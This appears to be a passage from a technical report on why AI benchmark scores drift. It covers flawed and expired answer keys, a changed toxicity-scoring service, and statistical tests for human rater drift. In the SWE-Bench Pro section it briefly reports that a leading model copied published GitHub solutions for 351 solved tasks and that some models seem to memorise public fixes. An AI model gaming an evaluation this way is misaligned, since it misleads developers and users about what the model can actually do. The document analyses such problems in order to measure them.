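Scoring code applies the same rule every time, but it can misread a model that starts to format its answers differently, as happened in a well-known dispute about GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the model's March and June snapshots and reported steep falls on some tasks. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in behaviour (what the model does with a given prompt), not a loss of capability (what it can do with a suitable one). Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised their paper, and the new figures resolve part of the dispute.

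One task asked for programs that solve 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted code against tests. The prompt asked for the code only. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which help a chat window display it but stop it from running. The original paper counted those outputs as failures. The revision also reports results after removing everything that isn't code:

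| Scoring rule for GPT-4's output | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit it as written | 52% | 10% | −42 |
| Remove the non-code text first | 52% | 70% | +18 |

The 18-point gain is nine problems, so some of it may be chance, but the formatting caused the entire collapse. Both scoring rules are useful. A company that fed GPT-4's output straight into another program would have had a broken product in June, while someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 had become worse at programming needs the second row.

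The other disputed task was to say whether a number is prime. At first the test contained 500 prime numbers and no others, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that neither version could do the task, because the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

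The revised paper tests 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still falls from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since the published breakdown implies that this version recognized only about 2% of the primes. The March result doesn't fit, because even if that version got every prime right, it must have recognized at least 68% of the composites to reach 84%.

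The disagreement probably arose because the two studies used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version could apparently identify composites with a small factor and guessed on the rest. The same two snapshots therefore look 33 points apart on Chen, Zaharia and Zou's composites but equally bad on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

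Most of that gap depends on the prompt's instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's March version followed it, with answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version ignored it and averaged 4 characters. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a difference of about 9 points. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that behaviour had changed, although it doesn't prove that the June version could still reason as well as the March one.

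A rigid rule can also exaggerate progress. On questions that require several Wikipedia searches, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case the March version had found the right answer, but the program around it expected a particular format and returned an error. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did not rescore those answers, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from formatting.

The rules stayed the same, so none of this is evaluator drift. Drift begins when somebody repairs a rule and an old output gets a new score. A team that has saved its models' full outputs, not only the scores, can then rescore them all with the repaired rule.

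### Answer keys that were wrong from the start

Correcting an answer key can raise one model's score and lower another's. The effect on a model is

change in score = share of questions corrected × (agreement with the new key − agreement with the old key)

where agreement is the model's rate on the corrected questions only.

Coding benchmarks have had large corrections recently. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real faults in open-source software. The model writes a patch, and hidden tests, which act as the answer key, check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. One test, for example, requires a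 function named get_annotation, although the task never mentions that name.

That amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that could neither guess nor remember such details would score at most about 84%, however well it programmed. The best score had recently risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Some models do seem to remember the details, which is possible because the original fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Near 84%, a higher score may therefore mean that a model has seen more of the solutions.

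OpenAI examined tasks that a model tended to fail. Overly strict tests turn up among such tasks, and correcting them raises scores. Audits of accepted patches find the opposite fault, tests that are too weak. The SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests and applied them to the 30 leading submissions on SWE-bench Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that these tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that all 30 submissions changed rank. *TestJack* (2026) describes a separate audit of accepted solutions, which lowered the pass rate from 80.5% to 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 51.4% to 36.4% on its successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

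Whether a correction raises or lowers a score therefore depends partly on which results the auditors check, since an audit of failures can hardly lower a score and an audit of passes can't raise one. To learn whether a benchmark is too strict or too lenient overall, auditors need a random sample of both. They also need to check their own repairs. The SWE-ABS team found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too closely tied to the reference solution, and had to revise or remove them.

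OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Leading models had already reached 80.3%, more than the roughly 70% of tasks that are sound, so they must have passed some broken ones. Some tests were too lax, and others demanded details that a model could guess or look up.

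Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Their repairs moved scores in several ways:

- The old grading program crashed on some patches that edited the same file as the tests. This had failed 44 runs by two models. The new program can grade such patches, so the same output gets a different score.
- In one task, the tests expected the name "Sample" where the instructions led models to report "Sample.app". No system had solved it. After engineers added the missing rule, all five systems did. Here the question changed, and the models wrote different code.
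- One leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The loss of 114 tasks is worth about 16 points on the original benchmark.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. A chart that ran from 80.3% on the old version to 99.4% on the new one would combine the effects of better models, fairer grading, clearer instructions, less copying and the removal of 89 tasks. Running an older model on the new version would show how much the changes to the benchmark contributed. Readers also have to check which test a score refers to, because another team has published its own repaired version, called SWE-Bench Pro Verified.

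Developers build new benchmarks out of old ones, so wrong answers in an old key can carry over into the new one. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks for such errors using the answers of 114 models. Stronger models agree with the key more often than weaker ones when a question is sound, so if agreement falls as ability rises, the key is probably wrong. GPT-5.4 judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be errors, although it is itself a language model. One label had favoured an answer claiming that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

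Several of these benchmarks test reward models, which score outputs during training. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them. Suppose that 5% of the questions on a two-option test have the wrong label. Correcting those labels would lower Skywork's score on those questions from 78% to 22%, and its overall score by 2.8 points. The other models' score on those questions would rise from 38% to 62%, and their overall score by 1.2 points. The gap between Skywork and the others would therefore shift by 4 points without any change to the models.

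### Answers that have expired

Some answers were right when the benchmark appeared and have since become wrong. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answer keys for time-sensitive questions in five factual benchmarks with answers found online in July 2025. Between 24% and 64% of the keys for these questions no longer matched. The shares of whole benchmarks are smaller.

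The 64% figure for BoolQ looks too high. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions, so random answers would disagree with the key only half the time. The search for current answers was automatic, and reviewers judged about 10% of a sample to be wrong. BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question. When Jiang and colleagues included the passage, models gave the old answers more often. That is reasonable if the questions are about what the passage says, in which case many of BoolQ's keys have not expired.

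An outdated answer key lowers a model's score when the model gives a current answer. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini gave a current answer that the key marked wrong in 24% of cases, compared with 10% for the older Llama 2 7B. A company that switched from the Llama model to GPT-4o mini would therefore measure less improvement than it got. Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated keys affect newer models more, but their data only partly support this. Across four Llama models released between July 2023 and September 2024, the share of such cases stayed between 9.5% and 11.4%.

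When an answer key goes out of date, the same answer still gets the same score, so the evaluator has not drifted. But the test now measures how well a model remembers an earlier state of the world. Updating the key restores the test's original purpose, but new scores can no longer be compared with old ones. Adding a date to the question, such as "in May 2019", keeps the key valid but turns a question about the present into one about history.

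### A scoring service that changed without notice

Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. For years researchers used it to measure how often language models write abusive text. Jigsaw retrained the model behind it from time to time, often without announcing it, and users could not request an earlier version.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the consequences by rescoring old texts. RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke models into toxic continuations. Its published scores, from 2020 or earlier, put 21,744 of the openings above 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic". When the unchanged collection was rescored in February 2023, only 11,676 openings were above the threshold,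 a fall of 46%, although the paper's text gives 49%.

Mixing old and new scores distorted comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored each of its 37 models when that model joined, and kept the result. When the benchmark was only about six months old, rescoring changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, because many models had nearly equal scores.

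Research papers had the same problem when they copied rival methods' scores from earlier publications. UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, had a published score of 33.2% on a measure of worst-case toxicity, where lower is better. The same outputs scored 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them. A new method that scored 28% under the current standard would have seemed better than UDDIA's published result, although UDDIA's outputs scored lower under that same standard.

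Rescoring only the continuations creates a subtler error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic openings. If they keep the old labels for the openings, the "toxic" group still contains about 10,000 openings that the newer version scores as non-toxic. Models then look less toxic than they would if the same version had scored both openings and continuations.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that authors publish their models' outputs and date every score. They also suggest that benchmarks like HELM keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the benchmark should rescore every model. The control texts would serve as anchor responses and reveal evaluator drift even when a vendor doesn't announce a change.

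This remedy will soon be unavailable because Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. After the closure, nobody will be able to check those results or score a new model in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, and scoring the same texts with a successor would show how its standard differs. But nobody can use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored text that no one submitted before the closure.

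### The American reading scores of 1986

Questions can become harder even when their wording stays the same. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what they know over time. Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) report in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* that the 1986 results suggested reading had declined substantially among 9- and 17-year-olds since the previous assessment, while improving slightly among 13-year-olds.

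Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that the result was apparently the first of its kind in the programme's 18 years. Officials doubted it and postponed publication, and the eventual report made no comparison with earlier years.

*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) lists several changes to the assessment since 1984: a new definition of the age groups, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and the inclusion of four subject areas, reading among them. Any of these could affect a score by changing who takes the test, how much schooling they have had, or what else they must answer in the same sitting.

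According to a second article by Rothman, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (1988), most members of an expert panel thought that the technical changes to the test might have hurt poorer students and so pulled down the averages. Jeanne Chall, a professor of education at Harvard, disagreed and argued that the decline was real. Researchers could not settle the matter from the 1986 data, because the pupils and the test had changed at the same time.

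NAEP therefore ran an experiment during its 1988 assessment, which Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analyzed in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Comparable random groups of pupils answered reading questions in either the 1984 or the 1986 format, each with its own booklets and procedures. The questions had the same wording in both formats, but their order, the material around them and the timing differed. Since both groups took the test in the same year, a change in the nation's reading could not explain a difference between their scores. The same questions proved harder in the 1986 format, which explained much of the apparent decline.

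If the format affected pupils as much in 1986 as in 1988, subtracting its effect from the apparent fall leaves the part that may be a real decline.

Test procedures can affect AI benchmark scores too. Dan and colleagues gave three models the same 642 coding tasks with three harnesses. GLM-5.3's score varied by 0.9 points between harnesses and Inkling's by 7.5. In the main test, each task had a 50-minute limit, which Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 78 times. Sixty-five of those attempts passed anyway, so a longer limit could have added at most 13 tasks, or 2 points.

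Anchor items, the questions a developer carries over to link two versions of a test, are therefore reliable only if the test conditions also stay the same. If a developer has to change the harness, the time limit or the order of the questions, it can copy the 1988 experiment by running the same models in both formats on the same date. Because harnesses affect some models much more than others, testing one model is not enough to measure the difference.

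## Does agreement between raters show that their standard has held?

Editing a prompt or answer key leaves a written record, but human raters can change their standard without anyone, including themselves, noticing. The usual check is to have two people mark the same answers and count how often they agree. Palermo, in *The Quest for Consistency*, reports that American state testing programmes typically have 10–20% of written answers marked twice for this purpose. AI teams publish the same statistics about their annotators. High agreement shows that the raters shared a standard when they marked those answers, but not that they used the same standard a year earlier.

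### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement, or exact agreement, is the share of answers to which two raters give the same mark. Some of this agreement is due to chance. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them.

Cohen's kappa (κ) removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater gave out passes at random at their own pass rate. For pass-or-fail marks, pₑ is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On longer scales, testing programmes often use a version that weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two marks.

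Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

It works with any number of raters and with missing marks, which suits annotation projects where different people mark different outputs.

The intraclass correlation is meant for numerical marks. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers:

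ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

Some versions leave out the variance between raters, so a rater who always gives two points less than a colleague doesn't lower the result. A reader therefore needs to know which version a team used.

What counts as good agreement depends on the task. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs NAEP, the American assessment that had problems with its 1986 reading scores. In *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*, NCES expects nearly 100% agreement on a simple mathematics question with two possible marks, but accepts 60% on a complex writing task with six. Kappa should exceed 0.7 for questions with two or three possible marks and 0.6 for those with four to six.

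### Raters who change together

Suppose that two raters, A and B, mark 100 answers as pass or fail, and mark the same 100 answers again a year later:

| | First marking | Second marking |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 40 | 60 |
| Both fail | 40 | 20 |
| Only A passes | 10 | 10 |
| Only B passes | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Each rater's pass rate | 50% | 70% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 58% |
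| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The answers are identical, so the whole 20-point rise in the pass rate is drift, yet agreement between raters stays at 80%. This is shared drift, in which all evaluators change their standard together.

Kappa does fall, from (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 to (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52. Alpha and the intraclass correlation fall too, from 0.60 to 0.53. All three fall only because passes have become more common, which makes chance agreement more likely. Kappa would have fallen just as much if the raters had kept their standard and marked a better set of answers, of which 70% deserved to pass. More lenient marking can also raise kappa. If the raters had started with 20 joint passes and 60 joint fails, and then relaxed their standard until their marks matched the first column of the table, kappa would have risen from 0.52 to 0.60.

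Agreement does fall when only one rater's standard changes. If only B had become more lenient and passed 20 of the answers that both used to fail, agreement would have dropped to 60% and kappa to 0.20. However, raters on one team read the same guidelines, discuss the same hard cases and see the same new models, all of which can shift their standards in the same direction.

The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* concludes more broadly that agreement statistics can't establish how much inaccuracy a set of marks contains, or what type it is.

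### Mixing old answers into the new batch

Examination programmes that follow a trend over years have their current raters re-mark some answers from an earlier year. They call this trend scoring, and the old answers are the anchor responses. Programmes should mix these unlabelled among the new answers, because raters who recognize them may try to reproduce the earlier standard.

TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for fourth- and eighth-grade pupils, does this on a large scale. Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, describe three checks for the 2023 round. To check consistency between colleagues, two raters in the same country mark 200 current answers to each question. To check consistency over time, current raters also mark 200 answers per question from the previous round as part of their normal work, and everyone who marks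 the repeated questions has to take part. To check consistency between countries, English-reading raters in all countries mark one common set of old English answers. The marking guides for repeated questions stay the same from one round to the next.

Agreement between old and new marks is usually almost as high as agreement between colleagues. For fourth-grade mathematics in 2019, TIMSS reports average agreement of 98% between two raters in the same country and 97% between old and new marks. The gap is wider on the question with the lowest agreement in each country, where the averages are 92% and 87%.

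An analyst who compares old marks with new ones can still miss drift by checking only the percentage of matches. In the invented example, suppose that 20 answers moved from "both fail" to "both pass" and nothing else changed. Each rater then repeats 80% of their own earlier verdicts. A and B also agree with each other 80% of the time on a single day, so comparing the two percentages would reveal nothing wrong. The drift shows up in the direction of the mismatches. The disagreements between A and B split evenly, ten each way, but all 20 of each rater's changed verdicts went from fail to pass.

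High agreement between old and new marks limits how far the pass rate can have moved. If the marks agree on 97% of answers to a pass-or-fail question, the pass rate on those answers can't have changed by more than 3 points. Looser tolerances allow much larger changes. For questions with two or three possible marks, NCES accepts agreement with earlier marks that is up to 8 points below the agreement the earlier raters had with each other. If the earlier raters agreed on 90% of answers and today's raters match 82% of the old marks, the question meets this criterion, even though the pass rate could have risen by 8 points or more. A team should therefore report the average change in marks alongside the agreement rate.

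Agreement between raters can't be calculated when each answer gets only one mark, as was the case in the Advanced Placement (AP) examinations, which American high-school students take for college credit. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, had a panel of very experienced raters choose benchmark essays and agree on a mark for each. Raters then received copies of these essays during the live marking. Because everyone marked them, the researchers could compare raters who otherwise had no essay in common and track each rater over time. Benchmarks can do this over several years only if the original marks are kept, because a new panel that set new marks every year would apply its own current standard.

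### When the choice of old answers looks like drift

Rescoring can also mislead teams that choose old answers according to the marks they received. Researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, have examined this problem in a series of reports.

Teams have good reasons to choose them that way. If 1% of a model's outputs are harmful, a random sample of 200 will contain about two. That is too few to show whether raters still recognize harm, so a team would naturally add more harmful ones. Exam programmes do the same with rare top marks, and NAEP picks part of its sample at random and part evenly across the marks.

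The trouble comes from luck in the original marking. Some answers with a top mark were excellent, while others were marked by a generous rater. A second rater would give some of them a lower mark, even on the same afternoon. For the same reason, answers with the lowest mark tend to get a higher one on a second reading. In a representative sample, these changes cancel out. In a sample with too many high marks, more marks fall than rise, and the current raters look stricter than the old ones.

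An example from McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, shows how large the effect can be. On a pass-or-fail question, 80% of answers originally passed. A second rater confirms 90% of the passes and gives a pass to 40% of the fails. Today's raters behave in exactly the same way, so there is no drift at all:

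| Old passes in the sample | Pass rate, old → new | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the full set | 80% → 80% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% → 85% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 70% → 75% | 81% | 0.525 |

A sample with too many old passes makes the raters seem to have become 5 points stricter, and one with too few makes them seem 5 points more lenient. Agreement and kappa move in opposite directions, so a team could pick whichever supported its view. In most of the numerical examples McClellan and colleagues tried, an unrepresentative sample lowered kappa, which could lead a programme to pay for unnecessary retraining.

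They also looked for a statistic that the problem doesn't affect and found the odds ratio, which is the odds that an old pass will pass again divided by the odds that an old fail will now pass. It is 13.5 in all three rows of the table. But it is little use for detecting a change in severity, because it would stay the same if raters became more lenient in a way that doubled both odds.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give a starker illustration. The possible marks are 1 and 2, and the marking is so noisy that half the answers in each group get a 1 the second time and half get a 2. In each case, 100 answers are marked again:

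| Old marks | New marks | Average change | Paired t | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | 0 | 0 | No drift |
| 10 ones, 90 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | −0.4 | −6.83 | Much harsher |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 50 ones, 50 twos | +0.3 | +4.66 | Much more lenient |

The paired t-test is the standard way to check for a change in marks. It divides the average change by its standard error, and a result beyond about 2 in either direction normally counts as significant. Here the same marking behaviour passes as neutral, harsh or lenient with great statistical confidence, depending only on which answers the team took out of storage. (The printed table seems to have the headings for old and new marks swapped. The reading here is the one that fits its title, and the changes are new marks minus old.)

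Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) point out in an earlier report, *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, that the same problem arises when one scoring engine marks a set of answers and another marks a selection of them. A team that replaces its LLM judge and tests the new one on the outputs that the old one scored highest will probably find the new judge harsher. When Zhang and Yang compared two versions of Gemma on weak, middling and strong proposals, they avoided this problem because they sorted the proposals by the human reviewers' scores instead of the old judge's.

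### A test that allows for the selection

The simplest solution is to choose old answers at random or in proportion to the original marks. The usual test then works. If a team needs extra examples of rare marks, it can weight the results back to the original proportions. Donoghue and colleagues found that this weighting corrects the average, but it does not guarantee that the usual significance tests are valid.

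Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a conditional test that Donoghue and Carol Eckerly developed in earlier work. It requires a sample of answers that two raters marked at the original date.

1. Sort the old answers by the first mark they received.
2. For each first mark, collect the marks that a second rater gave at the time.
3. For the same first mark, collect the marks that today's raters give.
4. Compare the two collections, then combine the results for all first marks.

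Luck in the first mark affects both collections equally, so it cancels out in the comparison. The remaining difference is between the second raters of that time and today's raters.

Here is the pass-or-fail question again, with invented figures for today's raters:

| First mark | Passed by a second rater at the time | Passed by today's raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (80% of all answers) | 90% | 95% | +5 |
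| Fail (20% of all answers) | 40% | 55% | +15 |

Weighting by how common each first mark was gives a drift of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 points towards leniency. A team that re-marked 100 old passes and 100 old fails and compared the raw pass rates would have seen a rise from 50% to 75%. Fifteen of those 25 points would have appeared even without drift.

The version of the test that performed best does this calculation and divides by the standard error:

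E = Σ wₖ(x̄ₖ − ȳₖ) / √(Σ wₖ²sₖ²)

For each first mark *k*, x̄ₖ is the average mark from today's raters, ȳₖ is the average from the second raters at the time, wₖ is the weight and sₖ is the standard error of the difference. If each of the four percentages in the example comes from 100 answers, the standard error of the total is about 3.3 points and E is 2.1. That makes a drift of 7 points only just significant, so a subtle drift will not show up in a small set of old answers.

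Donoghue and Sgammato tested the method on simulated marks. They gave each answer an underlying quality, used standard statistical models to turn quality into marks, and created drift by changing either the raters' severity or how sharply the raters distinguished good answers from bad. They varied the number of answers from 50 to 1,000, the number of possible marks from two to five, and how they chose old answers. They simulated each of the resulting 78,750 combinations 1,000 times.

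When there was no drift, the paired t-test raised far too many false alarms if the sample had equal numbers of each old mark, and generally too many if it mixed equal and proportional selection. The conditional tests raised false alarms in only about 1–2% of cases on average, however the answers were chosen. When there was drift, the best version of these tests detected it 79% of the time on average, and practically every time in more than half of the combinations. Detection was weakest with 50 answers.

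The researchers also tried versions based on Cliff's *d*, which uses only the order of the marks. This is more appropriate in principle, because the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same improvement as the step from 2 to 3. These versions detected drift only slightly less often, so the choice matters little in practice.

The detection rates are probably optimistic for everyday use. The smallest simulated change in severity was half a standard deviation of answer quality, which is large for trained raters. The simulation also has no individual raters, since it generates the marks for each answer independently. In a real team of ten, one severe newcomer affects a tenth of all marks at once. The standard error in the formula would then be too small if the team wanted to draw conclusions about its raters in general.

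### How much do exam raters drift?

Field studies regularly find drift, but its effect on final scores can be small. Measurement Incorporated, a testing company, describes research by three of its staff on an examination that several American states used from 2016 to 2018. The raters' work included answers that experts had already marked, so the researchers could compare severity across the three years. Marking in mathematics was fairly stable. In English, raters became slightly harsher on short answers, while on essays they became slightly harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

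Much of that reassurance may come from how exams work. Raters' marks were only part of the result, and changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. When an AI evaluation consists entirely of one quality rating from one team, changes in that team's standard are not diluted in this way.

The longest record comes from Finland's national language examinations. In *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou followed 104 raters who marked the spoken Finnish of 59,899 candidates over 45 sessions between 2009 and 2019. Raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, by an amount that depended on the type of experience. Those who skipped sessions were more likely to mark inconsistently afterwards, which Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou link to losing contact with the community of raters.

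Raters may become more alike within a single marking period. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods as they marked an essay for California's Golden State Examination. The raters drifted towards the mean, with severe raters becoming milder and mild ones more severe. Drift of this kind should raise agreement, so a team's agreement could improve because individual standards are moving. The study also tried to test whether feedback prevents drift, but the comparison between raters with and without it failed. Hoskens and Wilson suspected that the group leaders, who passed the feedback on, had let it influence the raters who were not supposed to get it.

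Raters can change in ways other than severity. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analyzed the marking of the 2002 AP examination in English literature. As the marking progressed, some raters became significantly more or less accurate, and others began to use the scale's categories differently. Suppose a rater who used to give three answers 2, 5 and 8 points now gives them 4, 5 and 6. The average is still 5, but the gap between the worst and best answers has shrunk from 6 points to 2. If this rater marked an old AI model and a much better new one, the measured gain would shrink too.

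The weighted test above could miss this, because low marks that rise and high marks that fall may cancel in the total. Donoghue and Sgammato also tried a version that squares the result for each first mark before adding the results together, so opposite changes accumulate. It detected drift a little less often overall and was the only type of test to produce noticeably too many false alarms in some cases, mostly with 50 answers. A team can get much of the same benefit by looking at the separate rows before combining them.

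### AI annotation teams with high turnover

Exam programmes recruit, train and supervise their raters for a task that changes slowly. AI annotation often relies on contractors who join and leave between projects, and the outputs they rate change in style with every new model. The exam studies don't measure how fast annotation teams drift, so what follows is an inference from exam raters to AI annotators.

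A team's standard can change even if no individual's does. Suppose ten raters each pass 60% of a fixed set of outputs. Five leave, and their replacements, trained with the same guidelines, each pass 50%. The team's pass rate falls to 55%, although every rater who stayed is consistent. A supervisor who compared each rater only with their own earlier marks would see no drift. Including stored outputs in the current batch would reveal it, because the whole team's pass rate on them could be compared with the earlier rate.

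In the Finnish data, raters became slightly more lenient with experience. If annotators do the same, a stable team would slowly become more lenient, then turn stricter when newcomers replaced its veterans. But the direction is uncertain, because voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter the longer they used the site. The Finnish finding about skipped sessions may be more useful, because annotators often return after months on another project. A short requalification test on stored outputs would show whether they still mark consistently.

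Training can pass drift on from one group of raters to the next. If newcomers qualify by agreeing with their current colleagues, they learn whatever standard those colleagues now have, and agreement stays high even if that standard has drifted. NCES describes a safer procedure in NAEP. For complex questions, each rater has to mark a qualification set of answers that already have marks, and staff keep a written record of every change to the marking materials and review that record before the next round. The equivalent for an AI team is to qualify newcomers on outputs that the original raters marked.

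AI teams also have to deal with outputs that change over time much more than exam answers do. A fourth-grader's answer from 2019 looks much like one from 2023, but a chatbot's answer from two years ago may stand out by its length, its formatting or a remark about how recent its knowledge is. Raters who recognize old outputs may judge them differently. Even if they can't recognize them, the old outputs show only how the standard has changed for answers of that kind. A team can reduce both problems by adding outputs from each new model to its store and marking some of them a second time straight away. The second marks are easy to neglect because they seem redundant at the time, but a later team can't run the conditional test without them.

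If the stored outputs show drift, the team's options depend on when it finds out. Donoghue and Sgammato note that an exam programme may have to treat a repeated question as new, or drop it, which weakens the link between the two years. A team that marks the old outputs alongside the new ones, as TIMSS does, can find the drift early enough to retrain its raters and mark the affected outputs again.

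## How do statistical models separate severity from quality?

Re-marking old answers shows how far a team's standard has moved, but it doesn't make different raters' marks comparable. If Ana passes one answer and Ben fails another, the first answer may be better, or Ana may be more lenient. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, jointly estimates the quality of each output and the severity of each rater. It is a standard tool for scoring essays and oral exams, and researchers now apply it to human and LLM raters of AI output.

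### The many-facet Rasch model

A facet is anything that can affect a mark, such as the output, the question or the rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write the model as

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the output gets mark *k*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets the mark just below. Their ratio is the odds of the higher mark, and the logarithm of those odds is measured in logits. θ is the output's quality, δ is the difficulty of the question or criterion, and ρ is the rater's severity. τₖ is the threshold for mark *k*, which allows some steps between marks to be harder than others. For example, raters may often give a 6 out of 7 but rarely a 7.

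Suppose that an evaluator passes or fails each output, and that difficulty and threshold are both zero. The log-odds of a pass are then quality minus severity. Between two dates, quality rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and severity from 0 to 0.5:

| Chance of a pass | Old evaluator (severity 0) | New evaluator (severity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old output (quality 1.0) | 73% | 62% |
| New output (quality 1.5) | 82% | 73% |

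The published score is 73% at both dates, although the new output is better. The table also shows an interaction, because the new evaluator lowers the old output's chance by 11 points and the new output's by 9. In logits, it lowers both by 0.5. Equal steps in logits become smaller steps in percentage points near 0% and 100%, so a crossed table of percentages can show an interaction even when the new evaluator is uniformly stricter. Working in logits removes that kind of interaction, but not the kind that arises when an evaluator prefers one AI model's style.

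To separate the raters' severity from the outputs' quality, the method relies on outputs that several raters have marked. Take only the outputs on which Ana and Ben disagree. Under the model, the odds that Ana was the one who passed such an output are

e^(Ben's severity − Ana's severity)

Quality cancels out of this formula because it affects both raters equally. If Ana passed 73 of 100 disputed outputs and Ben passed the other 27, Ben is about 1 logit more severe. A pass from Ben is therefore stronger evidence of quality than a pass from Ana.

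Ana and Ben don't need to mark the same outputs if each shares some with Chloe, because her marks connect theirs. But if two groups of raters have no outputs in common, there is no way to tell from their marks which group is more severe. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore recommend planning the overlap in advance, with perhaps three to five raters per output. Having several raters per output is not enough if the same few people always work together.

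### What must stay fixed between two dates

Two dates are like two groups of raters with no outputs in common. Adding 0.5 to the quality of every output at the second date, and 0.5 to the severity of every rater at that date, leaves each difference between quality and severity unchanged, so the model predicts the same marks and fits the data equally well. More marks of the same kind or a better test of fit would not separate a change in quality from a change in severity.

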